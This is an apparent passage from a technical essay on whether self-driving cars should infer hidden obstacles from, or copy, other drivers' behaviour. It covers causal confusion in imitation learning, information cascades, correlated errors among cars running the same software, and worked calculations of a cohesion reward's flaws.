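Hanna and colleagues tested four simulated scenes, including one very similar to the stalled-car scene. Their planner repeatedly samples a possible combination of goal and obstacle according to its probability, then looks for actions that work well across the samples. It had fewer collisions than a planner that inferred only goals or one that prepared only for the likeliest explanation. In three scenes, they also tested what happened when the car could eventually see the hidden road user. Their planner then avoided every collision, but the one that prepared only for the likeliest explanation still crashed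 in the lane-change scene. Preparing only for the likeliest explanation can mean ignoring a 31% chance of an obstacle, which is high enough to justify slowing down.

In another test, a driver changed lanes when there was no obstacle. The program's estimated probability of an obstacle rose at first, then returned to its starting value of 10% after the driver turned off, because the turn explained the lane change.

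The main drawback is the amount of computation. The program makes two route plans for every combination of goal and hidden objects. With two goals and ten places where an object might be hidden, it makes 4,096 plans for each driver, although computers can work on them in parallel.

### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still developing this approach. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) lists inference from visible road users among the current learned methods for dealing with hidden areas. The main alternative is to calculate everywhere a hidden road user could go, but the paper criticises this method for overestimating risk and making cars too cautious.

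Learned methods can overestimate risk too. In *Don't double it*, Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues (2026) examined Scene Informer, a 2024 model that predicts hidden road users from the movements of all the visible ones. When they set it to catch most of the hidden road users, fewer than 2% of the points it marked as occupied were correct. Many of the false points were duplicates clustered around a real vehicle, but a planner would still have to deal with them all.

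The researchers' own model, MatchInformer, pairs each real road user with a single prediction during training, which discourages duplicates. They tested it and Scene Informer on Waymo's public driving recordings, using a score where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. With an allowed error of 2 metres, Scene Informer scored 0.18 to 0.27, depending on how much of the scene was hidden, and MatchInformer scored 0.28 to 0.40.

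This is a clear improvement, though still far from perfect. The scores also combine the ability to locate hidden vehicles that were visible a moment earlier with the ability to infer others from context alone. In one of the two scenes that Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate, both models missed a car that had never been visible.

Other researchers use vision-language models, which take in images and answer in words. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, collected 523 driving scenes in which a visible clue, such as another car's sudden braking, came before a hazard. The median time to the collision or near-collision was about 2.9 seconds from the clue, compared with 1.5 seconds from the hazard's appearance. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 43 metres to stop.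 At that speed it covers 30 metres in 1.5 seconds and 58 in 2.9, so reacting to the clue instead of waiting for the hazard could prevent a crash.

Liu and colleagues trained seven models to describe the scene, identify the clue, name the likely hazard and suggest an action. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. For one of the larger models, the average score for suggested actions rose from 0.60 to 0.81. Its score for explaining the hazard rose only from 0.36 to 0.39, well within the margin of error, and the model still made many unsupported claims about risk. Every scene led to a real hazard, so a model could do fairly well by learning to recommend caution. A harder test would include many scenes in which a car brakes for an ordinary reason.

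### When the real cause is not on the list

Landolfi and Dragan rejected inference because they doubted that engineers could list every reason for a swerve. This objection is weaker for physical objects, because an occupancy grid doesn't need a separate entry for a stalled car, a fallen tree or a mattress. Any of them would fill some of the grid's cells. Itkina and colleagues' grid has 4,200 cells, and the program can give each one a probability of being occupied without listing every combination of occupied cells.

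The objection is stronger for rules and customs. No cell in a grid can represent "make way for ambulances" or "drive on the lane markings through these roadworks". Bayes' rule also divides all the probability among the explanations the car considers, so omitting the true cause can lead the car to assign a high probability to a wrong one. If the only options are an obstacle and a clear road, then after three cars move right for an ambulance, the car assigns a 99.9% probability to something blocking the left lane.

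In that case the car would probably move right as well, which is correct, but for the wrong reason. At the roadworks, though, if it decided that an obstacle was blocking its lane, it might move fully into the next one, which the straddling traffic is partly using. A car with the cohesion reward would straddle the markings like everyone else if the drivers agreed closely enough.

Engineers can add "a reason not on this list" to the car's list of possible reasons. Suppose it has a prior probability of 0.1%, and 90% of drivers move over when it applies. If the other entries give each driver only a 2% chance of moving over by accident, three drivers moving over raises the probability of an unlisted reason to 99%. The 90% is a guess, and the result doesn't determine what the car should do, but slowing down or cautiously copying the others is often reasonable. Vision-language models might eventually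 identify causes that no engineer thought of, although Liu and colleagues' results suggest that they aren't yet reliable.

### When the driver is simply mistaken

Inference has a clearer advantage when one driver makes a mistake. If a driver swerves to avoid a shadow, the estimated chance of an obstacle rises to 31%, then falls to 4% when the next driver goes straight on. The cohesion reward also works well here, because the two drivers act differently.

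The approaches differ more when the self-driving car has its own view of the road. Suppose its camera detects 95% of obstacles, raises false alarms 1% of the time, and shows an empty lane. After one swerve, the chance of an obstacle is about 2%, too low to justify swerving. After two swerves it is 51%, so the car would still swerve in case the camera had missed something. The cohesion penalty is the same whether the camera shows an empty lane or gives no reading.

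Three mistaken drivers would probably fool both cars. Even when the camera shows an empty lane, three swerves raise the inferring car's estimate of the chance of an obstacle to 98%, because the calculation treats the mistakes as independent when the same shadow caused all three. The inferring car can still correct itself as it gets closer and its view improves. It can also slow down, whereas the cohesion reward favours copying the swerve.

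Sometimes the right response is the opposite of what the other driver does. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) describes two scenes at a junction where a building blocks the self-driving car's view. In one, a car on the main road rolls to a stop. The self-driving car infers that another vehicle is coming from the hidden side, so it stops too. In the other, a car on the main road stops for longer and shows no sign of turning. The self-driving car infers that a hidden vehicle is blocking the stopped car's path, and turns left through the gap that car has left. A self-driving car that copied the other driver would stop in both scenes.

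Nobody seems to have tested copying and inference on the same scenes. A fair comparison would need to include both swerves with causes the inferring car's designers hadn't listed and swerves made for no good reason, since each approach does best on the examples its supporters chose.

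## Do models trained on human driving copy the leader without being told to?

A car can end up following other drivers even if no engineer gave it a reward for doing so. Many newer systems use imitation learning, in which engineers train a model to reproduce recorded human driving. In the simplest version, called behavioural cloning, each recorded moment is a pair: $s$, what the sensors picked up, and $a$, what the human driver did. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ until its output $\pi(s;\theta)$ matches the human's action as closely as possible on average:

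$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi(s;\theta),\,a)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, behavioural cloning ignores the driver's reasons. Anything in the sensor data that predicts the action will reduce the mismatch, and the car ahead is a very good predictor.

### A shortcut at the traffic light

A hypothetical training set has 1,000 recordings of a human driver who is second in the queue at a traffic light.

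| Light | Leader | Human driver | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Waits | Waits | 600 |
| Green | Moves off | Goes | 390 |
| Green | Waits (stalled, or looking at a phone) | Waits | 8 |
| Red | Moves off | Waits | 2 |

A model could learn any of these rules:

| Rule | Mistakes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Go when the light is green | 8 | 99.2% |
| Go when the leader goes | 2 | 99.8% |
| Go when the light is green and the leader has moved | 0 | 100% |

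"Go when the leader goes" predicts human driving better than "go when the light is green", because a driver behind a stationary car can't go even when the light is green. If engineers test the model on more recordings from the same roads, it will again be right about 99.8% of the time, but it will be wrong every time a leader runs a red light.

The correct rule is only 0.2 percentage points better, so a slightly unreliable camera can make it worse than the leader rule. If the camera misreads the light 1% of the time, the correct rule makes about four mistakes, nearly all of them needless waits at green lights, while the leader rule still makes two. When the leader moves off and the camera shows red, the light is really green about two thirds of the time, so a model trained only to match the human should go. With these numbers, going is the better match whenever the camera misreads more than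 about 0.5% of lights.

The training has worked as designed here. It counts waiting needlessly at a green light and running a red one as equal mistakes, although only running the red light can kill someone.

Real recordings also include drivers at the front of the queue, where the model has no leader to copy and must use the light. A model that learns to do this may also use the light when it is behind another car, but the training doesn't guarantee it. If some of the recorded drivers followed their leaders through red lights, the training doesn't penalize a model for doing the same.

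### The origin of causal confusion

Researchers call this problem causal confusion. It occurs when a learned model relies on something that accompanies the right action but does not cause it. The term comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Shortcut learning is a broader term for relying on any convenient pattern that stops working in new conditions.

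Their example is a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A model that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It matches the recordings almost perfectly, but on the road it never starts braking, because the light comes on only after the car brakes. A model that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for the pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

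De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the model's input. In Pong, the model with this extra information predicted held-out expert actions better but played worse. They also cite an experiment by Wang and others with cars in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Models that received the car's past path predicted human driving better than those without it, but covered only 54% of the distance in testing and had about twice as many collisions on average.

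To fix this, the researchers train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by experiment. They either ask an expert what to do in situations where different subsets lead to different actions, or let the model act and score the results. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ subsets. The traffic light example has two inputs, so there are only four subsets. Asking a human driver once what to do when the leader runs a red light would rule out relying on the leader alone.

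This fix works better for the dashboard light than for the leader. The dashboard light never causes braking, so the model can safely ignore it. The car ahead does affect whether it is safe to go, so the right subset of inputs contains both the leader and the traffic light. A model with exactly those inputs could still combine them badly.

### Copying the leader and copying oneself

Much of the later research on causal confusion in driving is about the car's own past motion rather than other vehicles. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the term "copycat problem" for a model learning to repeat its own previous action.

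If a car waits at a light for 30 seconds and chooses an action ten times a second, a model that always repeats its last action is right for 299 of 300 choices, but the car never sets off. Copying a leader through a red light is the opposite fault, so fixing one may not fix the other.

A model trained to follow another car can learn to continue its own motion instead. *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a car trained to track the vehicle ahead, as in a convoy, using one camera. The model combines several frames by shifting the older ones to line up with the current view. The size of the shift reveals how the car has been moving, so the model can use it to keep the same speed instead of responding to the leader. To prevent this, the researchers added a mask that removes everything from the image features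 except the preceding vehicle.

They tested the system in a real car on a 1.5-kilometre route, behind a vehicle that stayed below 6 metres per second.

| System | Average error along the road | Average sideways error |
|---|---|---|
| Masked end-to-end model | 0.22 m | 0.14 m |
| Fixed rules, with radar and a radio link to the leader | 0.24 m | 0.16 m |
| Separately trained perception and planning | 0.41 m | 0.25 m |

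Matching the rule-based system with only a camera is a good result. The comparison does not include the same model without the mask, so the mask's contribution is unclear.

The mask also removes traffic lights. It stops the model from relying on the car's own motion by leaving it almost nothing to rely on except the leader. Engineers may want this in a convoy led by a careful human, but anywhere else the car would need a separate system to stop it at red lights.

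### Subtracting the context

In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to remove misleading associations during training. In their example, other vehicles in the training data brake mostly at junctions, so a model might learn to slow down at every junction, even an empty one, and react too slowly when a vehicle brakes somewhere else.

Their method is based on a formula from statistics called backdoor adjustment. If $S$ is what the model sees, $Y$ is the action and $Z$ is a background factor that influences both, then

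$$P(Y\mid do(S=s))=\sum_z P(Y\mid S=s,\,Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

The left-hand side is the probability of the action if somebody forced $S$ to take the value $s$, regardless of the background. In the made-up recordings, let $S$ be the leader moving off and $Z$ the colour of the light. The human went in 390 of the 392 cases in which the leader moved, or 99.5%. The formula instead weights each colour by how common it is overall. The human always goes when the leader moves on green and never when the leader moves on red, and 39.8% of the lights are green. The formula therefore gives 39.8%, which makes the leader's movement a much weaker reason to go than the 99.5% suggested.

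That calculation needs the two recordings of a leader running a red light, because the rest of the data doesn't show what the human does in that case. Whoever runs it must also know that the colour of the light is the factor to adjust for. CausalVAD groups the internal features of an existing driving model, VAD, into 19 typical contexts (ten for objects, three for the map and six for other road users) rather than starting with a list of such factors. It then estimates how much of each feature the context predicts and subtracts that part. If none of the groups corresponds to a red light, we have no reason to expect the subtraction to help at one.

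On nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, CausalVAD's planned path was on average 0.54 metres from the human's, compared with 0.74 metres for the small version of VAD. The share of planned paths that would have led to a collision fell from 0.44% to 0.11%, although two other systems in the comparison had slightly lower rates.

Tang and colleagues also tested how much the models rely on the car's own speed by feeding them false values. With the speed set to zero, VAD's error rose to 6.94 metres and CausalVAD's to 4.80. The researchers present this as evidence that CausalVAD depends less on the shortcut. But both errors grew about ninefold, so most of the difference already existed when the models had the correct speed. CausalVAD was clearly more robust only when the speed was set to an absurd 100 metres per second. In any case, a good planner should use the car's current speed, since it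 can't plan sensibly for a moving car if the speed input is zero. None of these tests altered the vehicle ahead.

### Learning from the road instead of the driver

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, blame the recordings themselves. A recorded driver may drift from the lane centre because of habit, weather or a clumsy hand on the wheel, and a model that has to reproduce the drift will look for a cause in the scene. Their training method makes three changes:

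- The model learns to choose a target lane from those it has detected.
- Where a recorded position is close to the centre of the target lane, the nearest point on the centreline replaces it.
- The model incurs a penalty if its planned path overlaps the predicted position of another road user.

Both this method and CausalVAD have results on Bench2Drive, a simulator test with 220 routes. The test is closed-loop, meaning the car's actions affect what happens next, so small mistakes can build up as they do on a road. A route counts as a success only if the car arrives without a collision or traffic violation.

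| System | Driving score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| VAD, small version | 42.73 | 14.18% |
| CausalVAD | 49.83 | 19.42% |
| VAD, base version | 42.35 | 15.00% |
| Perception-guided self-supervision | 78.08 | 48.64% |

The second improvement is far larger. A comparison within the same network is the best evidence that it comes from the training method. In merging and overtaking scenes, success averaged 14.9% with imitation alone and 54.2% with all three changes, while the average distance from the recorded path changed little, from 0.87 to 0.77 metres. A version with no imitation loss strayed 2.89 metres from the recorded path and still succeeded 33.4% of the time. Closeness to recorded human driving is evidently a poor guide to how well a model drives.

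The method does less for the traffic-light problem. A car that runs the light follows the same lane centreline as a car that waits, so the network still has to learn timing from the recordings. The overlap penalty wouldn't help either if the leader is pulling away and there is no cross traffic. Huang and colleagues did train the network to detect traffic lights, which should help, but traffic signs were its weakest area relative to its rivals. It succeeded in 43.7% of those scenes, compared with 52.1% for DriveTransformer, which it beat in every other category.

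### Does reasoning in words help?

Some researchers have trained vision-language models to reason about counterfactuals, such as whether an accident would have happened without a certain car, before choosing an action. In principle, a model that can do this should also infer that the light would still be red if the leader had not moved.

In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) tested whether the training has this effect. They trained five open models on accident videos, with and without a counterfactual reasoning step, and had them choose between stopping, slowing and keeping speed. They then masked part of each video before the collision and counted how often each model's decision changed. The table shows one typical model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and the most selective one, InternVL2-2B.

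| | Object that caused the accident masked | Irrelevant objects masked | Background masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| The same, with counterfactual reasoning | 52.4% | 54.6% | 51.9% |
| InternVL2-2B | 40.8% | 36.7% | 38.5% |
| The same, with counterfactual reasoning | 45.1% | 40.4% | 41.6% |

People given the same task changed their decisions mainly when the mask hid the cause of the accident, but the models changed theirs nearly as often when it hid a patch of background. Because hiding anything changes the models' decisions almost half the time, it would be hard to tell whether such a model relies on the leader.

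Counterfactual reasoning mostly made the models more cautious. When stopping was correct, Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose it 45.7% of the time with this reasoning and 21.7% without. But in ordinary driving with no accident, it wrongly stopped or slowed in 69% of videos, up from 25%. Further training by trial and error did not remove this bias toward caution.

A more cautious model would probably follow fewer leaders through red lights. In a test where every leader runs a red light, counterfactual reasoning could therefore appear to stop the copying even if it only made the model more cautious.

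### What happens when researchers remove other vehicles

The most direct way to test whether a model depends on another vehicle is to delete that vehicle and run the model again. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) did this with recordings from the self-driving car company Waymo. Five people watched each scene and marked every road user that might influence the self-driving car. The researchers counted a road user as causal if at least one of the five marked it, and on average only 13% qualified.

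They then deleted all the other road users and asked several models to forecast the car's path. Each model produced six possible paths, and its error was the average distance between the best of them and the true path. Deleting road users who supposedly made no difference changed the error by 0.07 to 0.23 metres per scene, or 25 to 38% of its original size. The error changed very little in most scenes, but by more than a metre in a few.

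These figures include changes in either direction, and many forecasts improved. Deleting most of the traffic also makes scenes emptier than those in the training data, which may explain some of the change. Roelofs and colleagues found that more training data helped, as did randomly deleting irrelevant road users during training.

They also deleted all the causal road users, which would normally include a car directly ahead. For the one model whose results they plot in detail, the forecast error again changed little in most scenes. This is weak evidence against heavy reliance on the leader, because the car's own recent motion may have been enough to forecast most paths, and a forecast error doesn't show whether a car would have stopped.

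In *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, Li, Chan and Chen (2020) trained a model to label driving videos "Go" or "Stop". They then took videos where the driver stopped, erased one road user at a time, and defined the reason for stopping as the road user whose removal pushed the model furthest towards "Go". This method found the right vehicle in 92.9% of congestion scenes, but the right pedestrian in only 35.7% of scenes where someone was crossing. This model, at least, connected stopping with the car ahead much more reliably than with a pedestrian, though a car that fills the middle of the picture is also easier to locate.

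The same paper notes that when a queue waits at a red light, human labelers record the car in front as the reason the driver stopped, but removing that car shouldn't make the driver go, because the light is still red. The researchers could have tested this with their method by erasing the leader at red lights and counting how often "Stop" became "Go", but they left stops at red lights out of their evaluation.

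More encouragingly, a simulated driving model called DriveInsight learned to use traffic lights. When Li, Li and colleagues (2024) removed its traffic-light input in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, its driving score fell from 95.30 to 49.74. When they changed a green light to red, the car braked before the stop line. Removing its list of obstacles, which includes other vehicles, lowered the score only to 94.86, but the model could still detect obstacles with its cameras and laser scanner.

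DriveInsight had an easier task than a model trained on human driving. The simulator supplied the colour of each light directly, so no camera could misread it. In the made-up example, the correct rule beats the leader rule when the colour is never misread. DriveInsight also learned from a rule-based program instead of people, and the researchers threw out every route on which that program ran a light.

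### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured how often a model follows a leader through a red light, and the made-up example only shows why one might. To find out how often it happens, researchers would have to change what the leader does, because deleting vehicles can't create a leader who runs a light.

A simulator makes this fairly easy to test. Researchers would stop the car at a red light behind a leader that drives off, and count how often the car follows. They would then repeat the run without a leader to find out how often the car runs the light by itself. The car should stand still for the same length of time in both, so that its own past motion can't explain a difference. If a model follows the leader in 2% of runs, it would take about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. The test would also need green lights, with leaders that move off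 and leaders that stay put, because a car that never moves would pass every red-light run.

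## When is agreement among drivers a bad guide?

A car that copies other drivers depends on those drivers being right, whether the copying comes from a reward term or from its training data. Landolfi and Dragan use agreement as the test, because if all the drivers around the car do the same thing, they probably have a good reason. They often do, but drivers also agree because they are going to the same place, breaking the same rule, making the same mistake, driving vehicles unlike the car, or copying one another. Sometimes the drivers are right, but the car detects this too late.

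### Right for them, wrong for the car

The three drivers who took the highway exit made no mistake. Their agreement was misleading because roads sort drivers by destination. An exit lane collects drivers who want the exit, so those directly ahead are especially likely to make the same choice. Agreement among more drivers isn't necessarily a better guide. After a football match, two hundred cars in a row may turn towards the motorway, but for a self-driving taxi bound for a hotel across the street, they are no more useful a guide than three.

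Leaders may also have different abilities from the car following them. A high truck can cross water that would stall a small car, so its crossing is evidence only that high trucks can pass. If two high trucks cross in a row, they agree perfectly, but their agreement doesn't show that a small car can cross. The cohesion reward compares only movements, so it ignores the type of vehicle.

Other drivers are also a bad guide when they have rights that the car lacks. Three buses that pull into a bus lane one after another move almost identically, but a car that copies them breaks the law. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes the Californian "traffic break", in which a patrol car turns on its lights and zigzags slowly across every lane so that nobody can pass. A car that copied the patrol car would weave across the highway behind it.

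In a traffic break, though, copying the rest of the traffic would be right, because everyone else slows down and stays behind the patrol car. The cohesion reward might work quite well here. If one patrol car is weaving and ten ordinary cars are driving slowly in their lanes, speed varies little and sideways movement varies much more, so the reward encourages the car to slow down more strongly than it encourages it to weave. That incentive could have helped a Waymo that tried to drive past a traffic break in November 2026.

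### Wrong together

Drivers who break a rule together have often judged the road correctly. If five drivers in a row roll through a stop sign at walking pace, all five may have seen that the crossing road was empty. They share a willingness to skip the stop, but their agreement is not evidence that the stop is optional. A self-driving car can't distinguish this shared rule-breaking from a local custom it ought to follow, such as straddling the lane markings at roadworks, using the drivers' movements alone.

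A shared misperception is harder to spot, because the drivers don't know about it. Suppose a road crew has moved a lane half a metre to the right, but in low sun the old markings shine more brightly than the new ones. Driver after driver will keep too far left. Averaging over more drivers doesn't remove this error, because the glare misleads them all in the same direction. If their errors had separate causes, some would drift left and others right, and the average would be about correct.

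The common cause can also be a phone. In 2019, Google Maps sent drivers near Denver down a dirt road that rain had turned to mud, and about 100 cars got stuck. One driver looked at the line of cars ahead and thought, "there's so many other people going, it must be OK", according to Spokane Public Radio's *Google Maps leads about 100 drivers into a muddy mess in Colorado* (2019). Her reasoning would have been good if the others had known the road. If they were following the same app, she was counting one piece of advice over and over. (Vehicle type mattered as well: the Miami Herald reported that smaller vehicles became stuck.)

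### How copying hides what drivers know

The Denver driver also treated the car in front as evidence, and the people behind her could then do the same with her car. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models what happens when everybody reasons this way. In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, and in this model they have sensible reasons to do so.

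Their abstract model translates easily to a road. Drivers arrive one at a time at a turning, and the road beyond it is equally likely to be open or closed. Each driver gets a private glimpse of the road, and this glimpse is right 70% of the time. Each driver also sees what all the earlier drivers chose, but not what they glimpsed. Going down a closed road is as bad as avoiding an open one.

The first driver has only their own glimpse to go on and acts on it. The second driver can work out from that action what the first one glimpsed. If the second driver's own glimpse agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two glimpses cancel out and the second driver chooses at random.

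| First two drivers | How it happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose correctly | Two correct glimpses (49%), or one correct glimpse and a coin toss that follows it (10.5%) | 59.5% |
| Both choose wrongly | Two wrong glimpses (9%), or one wrong glimpse and a coin toss that follows it (10.5%) | 19.5% |
| They choose differently | Two different glimpses, and the second driver's coin toss goes against the first | 21% |

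Suppose the first two drivers take the turning, but the third glimpses a barrier. Two drivers who agree are right about three times as often as they are wrong (59.5 to 19.5), while the third driver's glimpse favors a closed road by 7 to 3. Together, these odds give a 57% chance that the road is open, so the third driver should take the turning despite glimpsing the barrier.

The third driver would have taken it without the glimpse too, so that choice gives the fourth driver no new information. The fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that. If the first two drivers choose differently, their choices cancel out and the process starts again with the third. The chance that a cascade settles on the wrong choice is therefore

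$$\frac{0.195}{0.595+0.195}\approx 0.247$$

or about a quarter. For a glimpse that is right with probability $p$, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, give the probability of ending up in a correct cascade as

$$\frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

which is 75.3% when $p$ is 0.7. A driver alone on the road would have been right 70% of the time. So a line of a hundred cars is barely more reliable than one driver, even though the drivers in it have plenty of information between them. If just 21 of them could compare their glimpses and go with the majority, they would be right about 97% of the time.

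Cascades also start quickly. In this example, 79% have begun after two drivers and 96% after four. In more than half of the wrong cascades that begin after two drivers, the second driver saw the road correctly but followed the first because of a coin toss. If drivers trusted their own eyes whenever the evidence was tied, only about 16% of cascades would be wrong. Similarly, Bikhchandani and colleagues show in the 2021 review that a slightly overconfident second person improves everyone else's decisions by revealing more of their own information.

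A slightly more accurate first driver can make the whole line less accurate. If the first driver is right 71% of the time and everyone else 70%, the second driver should defer to the first. Everyone's choice then depends on what the first driver saw, so the line is right only 71% of the time, instead of the 75% it would reach if the first driver were also right 70% of the time.

A cascade is also easy to break, since so little evidence supports it. A driver whose own view is right 80% of the time should go against the line when the two conflict, however long the line is. Public information, such as a flashing sign that everyone can see, also helps. One set of calculations in the 1992 paper assumes that each person's own signal is right 75% of the time. The share of correct cascades then rises from 81% to 86% if an average of one public signal arrives per thousand people, and to 98% if an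 average of ten arrive.

Real traffic differs from the model in ways that make cascades less likely. Drivers can do more than choose between two options. According to the 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues, cascades usually don't form when people can adjust their actions slightly in response to what they know, because their actions keep revealing information. A doubtful driver might take the turning but slow down, and the next driver might notice. Wrong cascades also don't form if private evidence can be arbitrarily strong, as *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) points out. A driver who reaches the spot where everybody has been swerving and sees bare tarmac has very strong evidence that there is nothing to avoid.

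A long series of drivers is fairly unlikely to swerve around nothing. Such cascades seem more likely where drivers can't tell whether they chose correctly until afterward, as with deep water or a closure beyond a bend.

### What a second swerve is worth

In the Bayesian example, a second swerve raised the chance of an obstacle from 31% to 95%, provided the drivers had judged the road separately. If the second driver does whatever the first does, a second swerve is certain with or without an obstacle. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds by 1/1, and the chance stays at 31%.

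Most drivers are presumably somewhere in between. Suppose a share $c$ of them copy the car ahead automatically, while the rest judge for themselves as before, swerving 90% of the time if there is an obstacle and 2% if there isn't. A second swerve multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{c+(1-c)\times 0.90}{c+(1-c)\times 0.02}$$

| Share of drivers who copy automatically | Chance of an obstacle after two swerves |
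|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 20% | 66% |
| 50% | 46% |
| All | 31% |

Even a little copying makes agreement among drivers a much worse guide. On a clear road, only 2% of independent drivers would swerve by accident, so if 10% of drivers copy, copying becomes the main reason for a second swerve. In the Chinese yellow-light experiment, the other car's choice shifted participants' choices by 40 percentage points. Swerving may be different, but a value of $c$ near zero would be surprising.

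But a driver who goes straight on must have judged the road independently, because one who copies automatically would have swerved. The $1-c$ cancels out of the calculation, and the chance of an obstacle falls to about 4% however common copying is. Where drivers copy a lot, a driver who acts differently from the others is therefore much better evidence than one more who does the same.

### Cars that run the same software

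Two self-driving cars that run the same software can make the same mistake without reacting to each other. If the software mistakes a plastic bag for a rock in one car, it will probably do so in the other. Two Waymos hit the same towed pickup truck in December 2023, and Waymo (2024) traced both collisions to one wrong prediction of how the truck would move. A group of seven entered closed freeway lanes on 18 May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). That filing with the American road-safety regulator lists 3,871 vehicles and estimates that all of them had the defect. The seven cars' agreement was therefore not seven independent pieces of evidence that the lanes were open.

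Statistics offers a way to count how many opinions there really are. Suppose several cars each estimate the same thing, such as how far to move over, and the errors of any two have a correlation $\rho$. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of $n$ such estimates is as accurate as the average of

$$n_{\text{independent}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. But correlation also reduces the differences between the cars. If the estimates have a variance of $\sigma^2$ when the errors are unrelated, the expected sample variance is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. The cohesion reward divides by the sample variance, so its penalty rises roughly as $1/(1-\rho)$.

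| Correlation between errors | Independent cars that twenty cars are worth | Rough change in the cohesion penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 times as large |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 10 times as large |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 100 times as large |

This seems to me the deepest problem with using variance as the test.

The more the cars share their errors, the less reliable their agreement is as a guide, and the more strongly the formula rewards the car for joining them. Human drivers also share errors in glare or fog, but less so because they differ in eyesight, habits and attention.

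A leader with the same software can still be useful if it has a different view. A car 50 metres ahead may see around a bend, so its braking gives the car behind new information. When both have the same view, the leader adds very little. Knowing the software's faults also helps in judging the leader's behaviour. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymos that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane, so one of those cars driving into the water was no evidence that the water was shallow.

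Letting self-driving cars copy one another, as Landolfi and Dragan suggest, could work between companies with different sensors and software, although shared maps or training data could still cause common errors. It looks much riskier within one fleet. Human drivers don't necessarily make independent choices either. In 2024, some human drivers and other Waymos followed a Waymo into a coned-off area, The San Francisco Standard reported in *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). So even when people and robots agree, they can all be repeating one robot's decision.

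### What the cohesion formula does

In all these cases, the cohesion reward uses how closely drivers agree as a substitute for how likely they are to be right. It also puts no upper limit on the penalty for disagreeing with them. In the worked example, where three drivers moved sideways by an average of 0.30, the penalty for going straight depends on the standard deviation of their movements:

| Standard deviation | Penalty for going straight |
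|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.02 | 225 |
| 0.005 | 3,600 |
| 0.001 | 90,000 |

For any finite reward for going straight, the right-hand column has a number at least as large. Even avoiding a collision is worth only 100 points in the toy planner.

Suppose the three drivers who pull out around the parked truck agree as closely as in the worked example, but the gap has closed by the time the self-driving car arrives. Waiting behind the truck incurs a cohesion penalty of 225. Pulling out incurs penalties of 4.5 for leaving the lane and 100 for the collision, a total of 104.5. The planner chooses the lower penalty and pulls out into the oncoming car, even though the sensors have detected it.

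If engineers set the collision penalty at 1,000 points, the car in this example would wait, but it would still pull out if the standard deviation fell below about 0.009. Any fixed penalty has such a threshold. None of Landolfi and Dragan's four scenarios tests this, because the car never has to choose between copying other drivers and avoiding something it has detected.

The formula also doesn't account for how many drivers agree, so two cars produce the same penalty as twenty with the same mean and variance. But two cars can easily agree by luck. If drivers' movements follow a bell curve, there is about an 8% chance that two of them will appear at least ten times more consistent than drivers really are, which makes the penalty at least a hundred times too large. With three drivers the chance is about 1%, and with twenty it is practically zero.

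More cars create a different problem, because the majority can outweigh the driver with the best evidence. If $n-1$ drivers make the same swerve and one goes straight, the penalty for going straight is $(n-1)^2/n$, whatever the size of the swerve. With three drivers the penalty is 1.3, and the toy planner stays in its lane. With seven it is 5.1, and the planner swerves. But the driver who went straight has just driven over the place where the obstacle was supposed to be. If the other six were copying, that driver is the only one whose behaviour adds much evidence beyond the first swerve.

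The sample variance is undefined when there is only one leader, and Landolfi and Dragan don't specify a minimum number of cars. A programmer could skip any group with only one car, but then a lone driver who swerves around a real obstacle would have no effect. Treating the variance as zero would be worse, because the penalty for differing from that driver would be infinite. Cars often follow a single vehicle at night, so a working version would need an explicit rule for this case.

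### When the warning comes too late

Even an independent, careful driver who swerves for a real obstacle may not give the car behind enough time. A car that travels at speed $v$, takes time $t_r$ to react and then brakes at a rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a one-second reaction and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, that is 30 metres plus about 64, or 94 metres in total. A leader 1.5 seconds ahead is only 45 metres away. If its driver swerves at the last moment, the car behind covers 30 of those metres before it starts braking and hits the obstacle at about 26 metres per second.

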